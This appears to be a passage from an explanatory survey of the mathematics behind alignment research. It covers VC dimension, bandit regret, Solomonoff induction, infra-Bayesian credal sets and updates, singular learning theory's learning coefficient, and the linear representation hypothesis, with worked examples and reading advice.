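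Sample complexity depends on the VC dimension of the class rather than the number of rules in it, which is infinite for thresholds. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds have dimension 1, because a threshold can accept or reject a single point but can't accept the smaller of two points and reject the larger. Rules that accept an interval have dimension 2, because no interval contains the outer two of three points and misses the middle one. For a given accuracy, the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension. If the dimension is infinite, no fixed number is enough.

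### Learning by acting

In a bandit problem, the learner repeatedly chooses an action, called an arm, and sees only that arm's reward. Its regret is the reward it loses compared with always choosing the best arm. If two arms have average rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, a learner that always picks the worse one has a regret of 100 after 1,000 rounds, and one that alternates has a regret of 50. A good learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so its average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

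Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, reviews a standard method called UCB, for "upper confidence bound". Over $N$ rounds with rewards between −1 and 1, the learner gives each arm the score

$$\text{average reward so far} + 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{\text{number of tries}}}$$

and picks the arm with the highest score. With 10,000 rounds, an arm that has averaged 0.3 over 100 tries scores 0.91. An arm that has averaged 0.1 over four tries scores 3.13, so the learner tries it again. This optimism is useful either way: if the arm is as good as its score, the learner earns a lot, and if not, the score soon falls. For two arms the regret is at most $8\sqrt{2N\ln N} + 6$. That is about 0.34 per round over 10,000 rounds and 0.042 per round over a million. No method can improve on growth proportional to $\sqrt{N}$ in the worst case.

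### The ideal Bayesian learner

Thresholds and bandits are narrow problems. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a learner for any sequence of data that a computable process could generate. It starts from Kolmogorov complexity: $K(x)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs $x$. Each computable process $\nu$ gets a prior weight of $2^{-K(\nu)}$, so simpler processes count for more, and the learner predicts with the weighted sum

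$$\xi(x) = \sum_\nu 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x),$$

where $\nu(x)$ is the probability that $\nu$ gives to the data $x$.

If the true process is $\mu$, then $\mu$ is a term in the sum, so $\xi(x) \ge 2^{-K(\mu)}\mu(x)$. Taking logarithms, the learner's total surprise exceeds that of someone who knows $\mu$ by at most $K(\mu)$ bits. If $\mu$ has a 1,000-bit description, the extra surprise is at most 1,000 bits over an infinite sequence, so the learner's predictions must become nearly as good as those of someone who knows $\mu$. Marcus Hutter's AIXI adds actions. It weights environments the same way and chooses the policy with the highest expected total reward.

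No program can compute either $K$ or the predictions exactly. If one could compute $K$, a short program could use it to find and print the first string with a complexity above a million bits. That short program would then describe the string in far fewer than a million bits, which contradicts the string's complexity. The predictions depend on what every program eventually outputs, and no algorithm can always tell whether a program will output anything more. Running more programs for longer gives better approximations, but never shows how close they are.

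### When the truth is not on the list

The one-line proof requires $\mu$ to be a term in the sum, an assumption learning theorists call realizability. A real agent can only use hypotheses it has the computing power to evaluate. An exact description of the world won't be among them, because the world contains the agent itself and much else. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* calls this the problem of irreflexivity, and quotes Kosoy's remark that Bayesian agents have "a dogmatic belief" that the world is computationally simple.

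Other agents make this worse. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. The strategy that learns to do well against everything in the class may lie outside it. If it does, and Alice plays it, Bob's assumption is false. Finding a natural class that contains the strategies that learn to do well against it is called the "grain of truth" problem, which is still open in general.

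A Bayesian can lose every bet against an opponent who can predict its choices. In a simple example, a player bets each round on whether a ball will be red or black, and all the player's hypotheses say that red has some fixed probability. The player bets on whichever colour has come up more often, and on red after a tie. An opponent who knows this always produces the other colour. The colours therefore alternate, and the player becomes ever more confident that red has a probability of 50%. The player expects to win half the bets, as flipping a coin would on average, but never wins one.

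The usual remedy, agnostic learning, drops the assumption about the world and requires the learner only to do about as well as the best strategy in a given class. This works for threshold-like problems, but Kosoy and Pathak note that it is often intractable for others, such as reinforcement learning, where the learner would usually need too much data even with unlimited computing power. Infra-Bayesianism keeps the idea of a true hypothesis but lets a hypothesis leave part of the world undescribed.

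### Measures, and sets of measures

An agent that runs indefinitely has infinite histories, and the earlier formula for an expectation fails for them because it sums over individual outcomes. Any particular infinite sequence of fair coin flips has probability zero, so the sum would be zero too. Measure theory instead gives probabilities to sets of histories. The set of histories that start with heads, heads, tails has probability 1/8, and an extension theorem shows that such values for all finite beginnings determine the probabilities of more complicated events, such as "half the flips are heads in the long run". A measure assigns sizes to sets so that the sizes of countably many non-overlapping sets add up to the size of their union, and an expectation is an integral with respect to a probability measure.

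A Bayesian hypothesis is a single probability measure. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis, in its simplest form, is a credal set, meaning a closed convex set of them. "Convex" means that the set contains every mixture of its members, and "closed" that it contains the limits of its sequences. The value of a reward $f$ under a credal set $\Psi$ is its lower expectation,

$$\underline{\mathbb{E}}_\Psi[f] = \min_{\mu \in \Psi} \mathbb{E}_\mu[f],$$

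and the agent follows the maximin rule, choosing the policy whose lower expectation is highest. As Kosoy's thesis points out, requiring closed convex sets costs nothing. The expected reward under a mixture is an average of those under its parts, so adding mixtures never lowers the minimum.

Suppose a ball is red with a probability $p$ somewhere between 0.3 and 0.6, and a correct bet pays 1.

| Choice | Expected reward | Worst case |
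|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | $p$ | 0.3 |
| Bet against red | $1-p$ | 0.4 |
| Flip a fair coin to decide | $\tfrac12 p + \tfrac12(1-p)$ | 0.5 |

The coin flip removes $p$ from the result. No other weighting guarantees more. Betting on red with probability $q$ guarantees $0.4 + 0.2q$ when $q$ is at most 1/2, and $0.7 - 0.4q$ when it is larger. A Bayesian never strictly benefits from randomising, because with a single value of $p$ one of the two plain bets is at least as good as the coin flip. The guarantee assumes that $p$ can't depend on how the coin lands. If it can, the worst case for the coin flip is 0.35, and betting against red is better.

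### Where functional analysis enters

Lower expectations don't add up as ordinary ones do. In the example, "1 if red" is worth 0.3 and "1 if not red" is worth 0.4, but the two together pay 1 for certain. In general,

$$\underline{\mathbb{E}}[f+g] \ge \underline{\mathbb{E}}[f] + \underline{\mathbb{E}}[g],$$

because a single distribution may not be the worst for both. The lower expectation is also monotone (raising a reward never lowers its value), scales with positive multiples, and goes up by $c$ when every reward does. Together with the inequality, these properties make it a concave functional, where "functional" means a function that takes other functions as inputs.

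The central fact is the converse, that any functional with these properties is the lower expectation of exactly one closed convex set. In the example, the value 0.3 for "1 if red" gives $p \ge 0.3$ and the value 0.4 for "1 if not red" gives $p \le 0.6$, which together recover the whole interval. With more outcomes, the proof uses a separation theorem: if a distribution lies outside a closed convex set, some reward has a smaller expected value under that distribution than under every member of the set. For finitely many outcomes this is ordinary geometry, in which a plane separates a point from a convex solid. For infinite histories the distributions form an infinite-dimensional space, and the proof requires the Hahn–Banach theorem, a notion of convergence for measures, and Frigyes Riesz's theorem identifying measures with linear functionals on continuous functions.

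This duality lets a researcher treat beliefs as either sets or functionals, whichever is easier. The set shows what an agent considers possible, while the functional is often better for defining new operations, including updates.

### Updating on evidence

The obvious way to update a credal set, applying Bayes' rule to each distribution in it, can make an agent abandon its own plan. In an example adapted from a puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the player wins \$1 at once. Otherwise the player learns that it is not yellow and bets \$1 on red or black.

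Before the draw, planning to bet on black is better. That plan wins on black or yellow, which has probability 2/3 whatever the proportion of black to yellow balls, while planning to bet on red wins with probability only 1/3 if there are no yellow balls. If the player then learns that the ball is not yellow, applying Bayes' rule to each distribution gives red a probability between 1/3 and 1, and black a probability between 0 and 2/3. The worst case is now 0 for black and 1/3 for red, so the player switches to red.

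Infra-Bayesianism avoids this by remembering the reward on the branches that did not happen. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, set out the rule for finite problems. Each element of the set is now a pair $(\lambda\mu, b)$, called an affine measure, which values a reward $f$ at $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + b$. Let $L$ be 1 on histories that agree with the observation and 0 on the others, and let $g$ be the reward the agent's plan earns on those others. The update is

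$$(\lambda\mu,\; b) \;\mapsto\; \big(\lambda\mu L,\;\; b + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[(1-L)\,g]\big).$$

The first part keeps the measure only where it agrees with the evidence, without scaling it back up. The second part adds what the plan would have earned elsewhere. For the urn, starting with $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 0$, the two extreme cases are:

| The 60 other balls | Measure left on red | Measure left on black | Offset $b$ | Value of red | Value of black |
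|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All yellow | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| All black | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The worst case is 1/3 for red and 2/3 for black, as it was before the draw, so the player keeps the same plan. A final step rescales the set so that a reward of 0 is worth 0 and a reward of 1 is worth 1, which is already true here. With a single distribution, the offset adds the same amount to every option, and the rule reduces to Bayes' rule. Sets of affine measures correspond to a wider class of concave functionals, called infradistributions, which need not scale with the reward.

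Researchers on imprecise probability already had several update rules. *When Do Credal Sets Stabilize?* (2025) lists the generalized Bayes rule (the one that made the player switch), Dempster's rule and the geometric rule. The generalized Bayes and geometric rules have another problem. According to *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017), an agent using either one can't learn from even the strongest data if it starts with no prior information. An agent that considers every distribution possible learns nothing under the infra-Bayesian rule either, so an infra-Bayesian agent can learn only if its hypotheses rule out some distributions.

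Aryal and colleagues also built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent, for problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. The update maps straight lines to straight lines, so the program needs to store only the corners of each set. Their agent had lower worst-case regret than classical agents in an environment with unquantifiable uncertainty. In Newcomb's problem, an accurate predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the player to leave behind a visible thousand. The agent also did well here, leaving the thousand behind.

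### What researchers have proved

Most of the theorems concern robust bandits, in which a hypothesis gives each arm a credal set instead of a single distribution. Each round, the learner picks an arm, an imaginary adversary picks a distribution from that arm's set, and the learner sees an outcome drawn from it. Regret compares the learner's reward with the best guarantee available to someone who knows the true hypothesis but not the adversary's choices.

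Kosoy's thesis gives a toy example about timing traffic lights. Residents of one neighbourhood make a steady number of leisure trips on average, but split them unpredictably between the beach and the cinema, perhaps in response to the lights themselves. An ordinary bandit model would need a fixed distribution for each setting of the lights. An adversarial bandit model allows change, but with infinitely many settings it needs the reward to vary with the setting in some regular way. In this example only the average total number of trips is steady, which is enough for regret of about $\sqrt{N}$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

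The theorem requires the learner to know the hypothesis class and the reward function, and to observe outcomes, not just rewards. Each hypothesis must also consist of linear equations about the average outcome, such as "beach trips plus cinema trips equals $\theta$". If hypotheses are inequalities about the average reward, regret is often much worse. The bound also gets worse when the solutions of the equations only graze the edge of the set of possible outcomes, because a small error in estimating the equations then greatly changes what the adversary can do.

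Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, reduced the bound's dependence on the number of unknown parameters from quadratic to linear. They also proved a general result about which classes are learnable, based on how much reward a learner must give up to tell similar hypotheses apart. If this amount shrinks fast enough as the hypotheses become more similar, and the learner can estimate outcomes well, regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. If it shrinks too slowly, no algorithm achieves a useful rate.

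The estimator resembles the market in logical induction. Each hypothesis is a bettor that profits when it is true and the market's predictions contradict it. An extra, pessimistic bettor profits when the market overestimates the reward. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays constant. No bettor can therefore profit forever, so the predictions can't keep contradicting a true hypothesis or overestimating the reward.

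They applied this to robust Markov decision processes, where each action has a set of possible transition probabilities. For $T$ episodes of $H$ steps, with $S$ states and $A$ actions, the regret bound is about $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$. The previous bound grew like $T^{2/3}$, so a thousandfold increase in episodes multiplies the bound by about 32 instead of 100. Rewards must be bounded, every episode starts over, and the algorithm isn't computationally efficient.

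Kosoy and Pathak addressed efficiency for a special case of robust bandits. The arms and outcomes are points in two balls, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations linking the arm to the average outcome. A simple version of their learner plays one arm for a block of $n$ rounds and averages the outcomes. It keeps an ellipsoid recording the directions in which outcomes have varied, and enlarges it whenever an average falls outside. Each enlargement multiplies the volume by at least a constant factor, so only about $\log n$ blocks cause an enlargement, and each of these adds at most about $n$ to the regret. The other blocks, about $T/n$ of them, add about $\sqrt n$ each, because averaging $n$ outcomes leaves an error of about $1/\sqrt n$. The total, roughly $n + T/\sqrt n$, is smallest when $n$ is about $T^{2/3}$, which gives regret of about $T^{2/3}$. Ending a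 block as soon as the evidence justifies it lowers this to about $\sqrt T$. The AI model GPT-6 Astra found that improvement, working from Kosoy and Pathak's notes.

The efficient case is narrow. Replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the natural shape for probabilities over a finite list, makes the problem NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP. Some other small changes have the same effect. In most of these cases, finding the best arm is hard even when the true hypothesis is known.

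These theorems cover learners that don't need a complete model of the world, but they leave out much of what makes alignment difficult. The learner is told the reward function, so the gap between a proxy and the real objective never arises. It can also recover from mistakes because each round or episode starts afresh, whereas a powerful agent might do something irreversible while it is still learning.

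### Older theories, and the charge of excessive caution

Sets of probabilities are much older than infra-Bayesianism, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes their "long pedigree". In another of Ellsberg's puzzles, one urn has 50 red and 50 black balls and a second has 100 in unknown proportions. People usually value a \$100 bet on either colour equally within each urn, but pay less for bets on the second. A single distribution can't explain this, because it would make the two bets on the second urn worth \$100 in total. With a credal set from 0.4 to 0.6, each is worth \$40 in the worst case.

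Isaac Levi introduced the term "credal set", and Peter Walley built a general theory of these sets. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived the maximin rule from axioms about preferences, much as von Neumann and Morgenstern had derived expected utility. They weakened the independence axiom so that it covers only mixtures with an option of constant value. They also assumed that a mixture of two equally good options is never worse than either one, which allows the coin flip in the ball example to help. Infra-Bayesianism adopts this decision rule. Its main additions are the update with an offset, hypotheses about worlds that respond to the agent's policy, and regret bounds for agents that must learn which credal set is correct.

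An agent that always plans for the worst can still learn to take advantage of a harmless world, without assuming in advance that the world is harmless. Otherwise, it might never cross a bridge it thinks could collapse, however many people cross safely. Appel and Kosoy argue that a learner can have several true hypotheses at once, and low regret means doing well against all of them. Suppose the ball in the earlier example is red exactly 30% of the time. The hypothesis "between 0.3 and 0.6" is true and guarantees 0.5, but "exactly 0.3" is also true and guarantees 0.7 to someone who bets against red. If both are in the class, a learner with low regret must eventually average about 0.7 or more.

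I think this answers the objection for repeated decisions, if the class contains the sharper hypothesis. It helps much less with a single high-stakes choice, where there is no time to learn. Low regret also means little if the class contains only vague hypotheses. For example, when the true hypothesis allows anything to happen, every policy has zero regret.

### What to study

Much of this requires no graduate analysis. The ball and urn examples use only finite probability, and someone who knows linear programming can solve larger problems of the same kind. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) removes probabilities altogether, and its opening definitions require only finite sets and trees. A hypothesis is a set of allowed outcomes, such as the ways a car can move whatever its driver does. A prediction is also a set, which must contain what happens and include nothing that the true hypothesis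 forbids. Depending on the hypothesis class, the best learner's number of mistakes over $N$ rounds is bounded, grows roughly like $\sqrt N$, or grows like $N$.

To follow Kosoy and Pathak's proofs, a reader needs linear algebra (including determinants and ellipsoids), convex optimisation, concentration inequalities, and the basics of NP-hardness. An advanced undergraduate could know all of this. Appel and Kosoy's paper also requires minimax theorems and comfort with distances between distributions.

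Infinite histories and the general theory of infradistributions require graduate analysis, including measure theory, compactness, convergence of measures and the duality theorems. Kosoy's *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* includes textbook chapters on functional analysis and probability for this purpose. Some open problems rely less on analysis. For example, nobody has yet found a polynomial-time algorithm that achieves $\sqrt T$ regret in robust Markov decision processes without seeing the adversary's choices, and work on this would rely more on optimisation and complexity theory than on measure theory.

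## How much algebraic geometry does singular learning theory require?

Many settings of a neural network's weights can represent the same hypothesis. Singular learning theory (SLT) is Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian learning for such models. Its main theorem depends on a deep result from algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations, but researchers can measure the theory's central quantity in language models without knowing any algebraic geometry.

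### Why the usual approximation fails

Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the research organisation Timaeus, explains in AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024) that textbook statistics relies on two conditions. Different parameters must give different probability distributions, and any tiny change to the parameters must change the distribution. The Fisher information matrix measures the effect of such changes. Let $K(w)$ be the KL divergence from the true distribution to the model's distribution with weights $w$, which is the excess loss. At a perfect fit, the Fisher information is the matrix of second derivatives of $K$.

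The earlier network with two weights and output $ab$ breaks both conditions. If its data have Gaussian noise with variance 1, then $K = (ab-2)^2/2$, which is half the earlier loss. The Fisher information at $(1,2)$ is therefore half the earlier matrix of second derivatives. Its eigenvalues are 5 and 0, so it is degenerate.

This matters when a Bayesian averages over all weights. For large $n$, the textbook method replaces the average by a bowl around one best point $w_0$:

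$$\int e^{-nK(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw \approx \varphi(w_0)\left(\frac{2\pi}{n}\right)^{d/2}\frac{1}{\sqrt{\det I(w_0)}},$$

where $n$ is the number of examples, $d$ the number of weights, $\varphi$ the prior density and $I$ the Fisher information. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, so here the formula divides by zero. The best weights form a curve, and no single bowl can approximate it. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which charges a model $\frac{d}{2}\log n$ for having $d$ parameters, comes from this approximation and fails with it. *Overview of Singular Learning Theory* lists other casualties, including the Cramér–Rao bound on how precisely data can determine a parameter.

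### Complexity as volume

Watanabe's replacement for the parameter count starts from a simple question: how much of the weight space has excess loss below a small tolerance $\varepsilon$? As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, this volume behaves like

$$V(\varepsilon) \sim c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, and $m$ is its multiplicity. A smaller $\lambda$ means that nearly perfect weights are more plentiful.

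Take one weight between −1 and 1. If $K = w^2$, the condition $K < \varepsilon$ leaves an interval of length $2\sqrt\varepsilon$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. If $K = w^4$, the length is $2\varepsilon^{1/4}$ and $\lambda = 1/4$, because the valley has a flatter bottom. With two weights and $K = w_1^2w_2^2$, the perfect weights are the two axes, and the nearly perfect ones form a cross-shaped region where the product of the weights is smaller in size than $\sqrt\varepsilon$. Integrating gives its area:

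| Excess loss $K$ | $V(\varepsilon)$ | $\lambda$ | $m$ | Share of weights with $K < 0.0001$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w^2$ | $2\sqrt\varepsilon$ | 1/2 | 1 | 1% |
| $w^4$ | $2\varepsilon^{1/4}$ | 1/4 | 1 | 10% |
| $w_1^2+w_2^2$ | $\pi\varepsilon$ | 1 | 1 | 0.008% |
| $w_1^2w_2^2$ | $4\sqrt\varepsilon\,(1+\tfrac12\log\tfrac1\varepsilon)$ | 1/2 | 2 | 5.6% |

The third row is a regular model, for which $\lambda = d/2$, as in the BIC. In a singular model, $\lambda$ is at most $d/2$ and often much less, since a parameter direction that never changes the output adds nothing to $\lambda$. $2\lambda$ can reasonably be treated as an effective number of parameters.

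### What a Bayesian learner prefers as data grow

The free energy $F_n$ is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to all $n$ examples, averaged over the prior. Lower is better. Under conditions that include a true distribution the model can represent exactly, Watanabe proved that

$$F_n = nS_n + \lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n + O_p(1).$$

- $nS_n$ is the total surprise of someone who already knows the true distribution. No model can beat this on average.
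- $\lambda\log n$ is the price of finding good weights. With $n$ examples, the learner can rule out weights whose excess loss is much above $1/n$. The remaining volume is about $n^{-\lambda}$, and minus its logarithm is $\lambda\log n$.
- $(m-1)\log\log n$ is a small discount for the extra volume that the logarithmic factor adds.
- $O_p(1)$ is a random remainder that stays bounded as $n$ grows.

The same coefficient governs prediction. After $n$ examples, the expected KL divergence from the truth to the learner's predictions is about $\lambda/n$.

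A local version of the formula explains why a learner can change its mind. Around one solution, the free energy is roughly $nL + \lambda\log n + C$, where $L$ is that solution's average loss and $C$ depends largely on how much prior probability lies nearby. A region's posterior probability is proportional to $e^{-F}$. Suppose solution A has a loss 0.001 lower than B's, while B is simpler, with a $\lambda$ lower by 8. Suppose also that the prior favours A, giving it a constant lower by 50. Then

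$$F_B - F_A = 0.001\,n - 8\log n + 50.$$

At 100 examples the difference is about +13, so the accurate, complex solution A is more probable. At 5,000 it is about −13, and the simpler B is about 500,000 times as probable as A. At 100,000 it is about +58, and A is more probable again. The prior dominates first, then complexity, whose effect grows like $\log n$, and finally accuracy, whose effect grows like $n$. If A and B were equally accurate, B would remain more probable after overtaking A.

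Researchers call such switches phase transitions. They matter for safety because equally good fits can differ on unfamiliar inputs, and the formula indicates which fit a Bayesian learner will favour. As Levine points out, the formula does not guarantee that the favoured fit does what the developers intended.

### Where resolution of singularities comes in

The volumes in the table were easy to compute because each $K$ had a simple form. In general the perfect weights can form a shape with cusps and complicated crossings. Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that a suitable change of coordinates, $w = g(u)$, always untangles such a shape. Near any point of it, up to factors that are never zero,

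$$K(g(u)) = u_1^{2k_1}\cdots u_d^{2k_d}, \qquad |g'(u)| = |u_1^{h_1}\cdots u_d^{h_d}|,$$

where $|g'(u)|$ is the factor by which the change of coordinates stretches volume. The coefficient is then the smallest value of $(h_j+1)/2k_j$ over all these points and coordinates, and $m$ is the number of coordinates that attain it together.

For example, let $K = (w_2^2 - w_1^3)^2$. The perfect weights form a curve with a sharp point at the origin. Substituting $w_1 = u^2$ and $w_2 = u^3v$, which covers the side where the curve lies, gives $K = u^{12}(v^2-1)^2$ and stretches areas by a factor of $2u^4$. The coordinate $u$ gives $(4+1)/12 = 5/12$. Near $v = 1$ or $v = -1$, $K$ vanishes like an ordinary square, which gives 1/2. Since 5/12 is smaller, nearly perfect weights are more plentiful around the sharp point than along the rest of the curve.

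Watanabe's theory uses Hironaka's theorem to prove that the volume law holds for every analytic $K$ (one that equals a convergent power series near each point) and that $\lambda$ is always rational. The theory also uses the theorem to control the random gap between the loss on the examples and the true loss. Divided by $\sqrt K$, this gap becomes $0/0$ at the perfect weights, but it has a well-behaved limit in the new coordinates. Researchers can also use the theorem to calculate $\lambda$ exactly for small models. Someone who only wants to follow Watanabe's proof can take Hironaka's theorem as given.

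### Measuring the coefficient in a trained network

Nobody can resolve the singularities of a network with a billion weights by hand. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2025), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, instead estimate the local learning coefficient (LLC), which describes the volume near one trained solution $w^*$. A program draws nearby weights with probability proportional to

$$\exp\left(-n\beta L_n(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|w-w^*\|^2\right),$$

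where $L_n$ is the training loss, $\beta$ sets how strongly loss counts and $\gamma$ keeps the draws near $w^*$. The estimate, as *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) writes it out, is

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\big).$$

The one-weight examples show why this works. If the loss is $w^2$ and the pull towards $w^*$ is negligible, the draws have variance $1/(2n\beta)$, so $\hat\lambda$ is exactly 1/2. For $w^4$ the same calculation gives 1/4. Theory suggests $\beta = 1/\log n$.

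The usual sampler, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), is gradient descent with random noise added at each step. *From Global to Local* (2025) compared standard SGLD with a version that adapts its steps to each weight, using attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words. When the step size was too large, the adaptive version crashed visibly, while standard SGLD could return plausible but wrong numbers. Researchers can check a sampler on deep linear networks, which only multiply matrices, because their exact coefficients are known.

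Language models have no such answer key, so Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) built one in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They studied how Pythia-1B, a model with a billion weights, predicts the right closing bracket in nested strings such as "( [ ] )" at 154 points in its training. They first identified a five-stage circuit that does the matching by removing or altering the outputs of individual components and observing the effect on the predictions. They then measured the geometry of all 144 components separately.

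Components whose causal importance changed between neighbouring checkpoints also tended to change in steepness, measured by the sum of the Fisher eigenvalues. The median partial rank correlation was 0.51, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Much of this correlation came from a trend shared across the whole model. A count of constrained directions, which is closer to the LLC, was more specific to each component. However, it did not track the growth of a circuit component that had already formed.

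Ji and colleagues also found a problem with the standard estimator at this scale. Its draws moved each weight by several times the weight's own size and changed the model's predictions, so they were no longer local. When the pull was strong enough to prevent this, the estimate reflected only the pull. This casts some doubt on earlier LLC estimates for large models. It also means the best evidence linking geometry to function in a large model comes mostly from ordinary curvature, which researchers could measure without SLT.

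Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, used the same kind of sampling for a different purpose. They varied the weights of a small model, Pythia-14M, around their trained values and tested it on 780,000 pieces of text, each paired with the token (a word or word-fragment) that came next. They recorded how the loss on each token varied with changes in each attention head. The loss should respond similarly for tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons.

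The responses formed 510 interpretable clusters, including words that start sentences, opening brackets after function names, and the exponent 2. Half of them matched features that sparse autoencoders, a separate interpretability tool, had found in a somewhat larger model. The clusters also stayed coherent in models of up to 1.4 billion weights. This is good evidence that the measurements pick up real structure. The findings do not test Watanabe's formula, because none of them depends on a predicted value of $\lambda$.

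### What the critics say

The most obvious objection is that Watanabe's theorem is about Bayesian posteriors, whereas developers train networks by gradient descent. Supporters such as Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *You Are What You Eat* that gradient descent may not find the weights that the posterior favours, but they say that the theory has still been a useful guide in experiments.

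Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, tried to close the gap by modelling late training as diffusion through a porous material. Under assumptions that include large batches of data, they found that training settles locally into a modified posterior that gives more weight to regions training can easily reach. Their experiments support this result, but the model does not predict which region training enters, and that may determine which mechanism the network learns.

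Joar Skalse is untroubled by this gap, because he thinks gradient descent behaves much like Bayesian sampling in practice. His complaint in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* is that SLT doesn't explain why neural networks generalise. A low $\lambda$ need not mean a simple function in any ordinary sense. His example is a polynomial with 15 parameters, fitted to a single point. As stated it doesn't work, because one parameter shifts the polynomial's value directly, which makes $\lambda$ equal to 1/2 at every perfect fit. But a model with one parameter makes his point:

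$$f(x) = (1-\theta^3)\,x^2.$$

At $\theta = 1$ the function is zero everywhere and $\lambda = 1/2$. At $\theta = 0$ the function is $x^2$ and the excess loss grows only as $\theta^6$, so $\lambda = 1/6$, which makes the parabola simpler than the zero function by this measure.

Skalse's own explanation is that in network architectures, far more weight settings produce simple functions than complicated ones. He says SLT leaves out the map from weights to functions. Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, replied in a comment that $\lambda$ depends on this map. Both have a point, since the map determines $\lambda$ but the general theorem doesn't give its value for a particular architecture.

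Murfet largely agreed with Skalse in the discussion beneath the essay. He thought SLT came close to explaining how a model with too many parameters can generalise at all. But SLT reduces the question of why neural networks generalise on natural data to the question of why their $\lambda$ is low, and Murfet conceded that nobody knows the answer. He thought the theory was mainly useful for understanding phase transitions and the structure that emerges during training.

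Dmitry Vaintrob also points out in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that the theorem fixes the number of weights and lets the data grow without limit, while real networks have enormous numbers of weights and finite data. Exact singularities are also fragile. If $K = w^4 + 10^{-6}w^2$, then $\lambda$ is strictly 1/2, because the squared term dominates very close to zero. But the volume shrinks as if $\lambda$ were 1/4 until $\varepsilon$ is around $10^{-12}$, so any realistic experiment would measure 1/4.

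Vaintrob argues that the experiments are valuable, but that the quantities they measure are familiar from statistical physics and make sense whether or not a singularity explains them. This seems right given the results so far. Researchers can use an estimated LLC to detect that something in a network has changed, but they need interventions like those of Ji and colleagues to find out what changed.

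### Two ways in

Timaeus's guide, *Learn about SLT*, separates an applied route from a theoretical one. The applied route assumes a background in machine learning. Newcomers read about estimating the local learning coefficient, work through notebooks for the devinterp package, and then try the method on their own models. They mostly need probability, multivariable calculus and eigenvalues, and must understand sampling well enough to notice when an estimate has gone wrong. The LOGML summer school project *Symmetry, degeneracy and effective dimensions of neural networks* likewise accepts people who know no algebraic geometry.

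The theoretical route assumes a background in mathematics, physics or statistical learning theory. It starts with Liam Carroll's introductory essays. The first, *DSLT 0. Distilling Singular Learning Theory*, describes the core theorems as rigorously proved and their relevance to alignment as speculative. According to the guide, it is essential to do pen-and-paper exercises alongside the essays. Of Watanabe's two textbooks, the 2009 "Grey Book" contains the full proofs, with quick introductions to algebraic geometry, manifolds and empirical processes (the theory of random functions built from data), but the guide warns that it is not easy to read. The 2018 "Green Book" has more exercises and takes the hardest technical results from the Grey Book, so it is probably the better starting point for most people.

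Calculating new learning coefficients requires algebraic geometry. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm for any polynomial in two variables, which shows how far exact methods are from handling a real network. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives only upper bounds at singular points, where an earlier formula doesn't apply. For help with such calculations, Shaowei Lin's resource page, *Singular Learning*, includes notes on computing resolutions and a library for the algebra program Macaulay2.

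Other theoretical problems call for different skills. Work on the gap between Bayesian learning and gradient descent, such as *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026), relies heavily on the theory of random processes. One of Levine's open problems, MAIS-06, suits someone comfortable with polynomials and computing. It concerns a small network that adds whole numbers modulo $p$ (keeping only the remainder after division by $p$). Known solutions build the answer from waves, with a single frequency in each neuron. The open question is whether every perfect solution near one of these with the lowest local coefficient has the same form. The first nontrivial case has $p = 5$ and nine neurons, and a single counterexample would settle it.

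## What linear algebra and geometry does interpretability theory use?

Singular learning theory is about a network's weights. Interpretability researchers also study its activations, the numbers a layer computes for a particular input. A layer with 4,096 units turns each input into a point in 4,096-dimensional space, so questions about what the network represents become questions about geometry.

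### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input, such as being about cats or having a happy tone. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network stores each feature as a direction in activation space. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims within this. The first is that the activations are a weighted sum of feature directions,

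$$y = \sum_i x_i\, a_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ in the input and $a_i$ is its direction. The second is that each feature has a linear probe, a vector $b_i$ whose inner product with $y$ is close to $x_i$.

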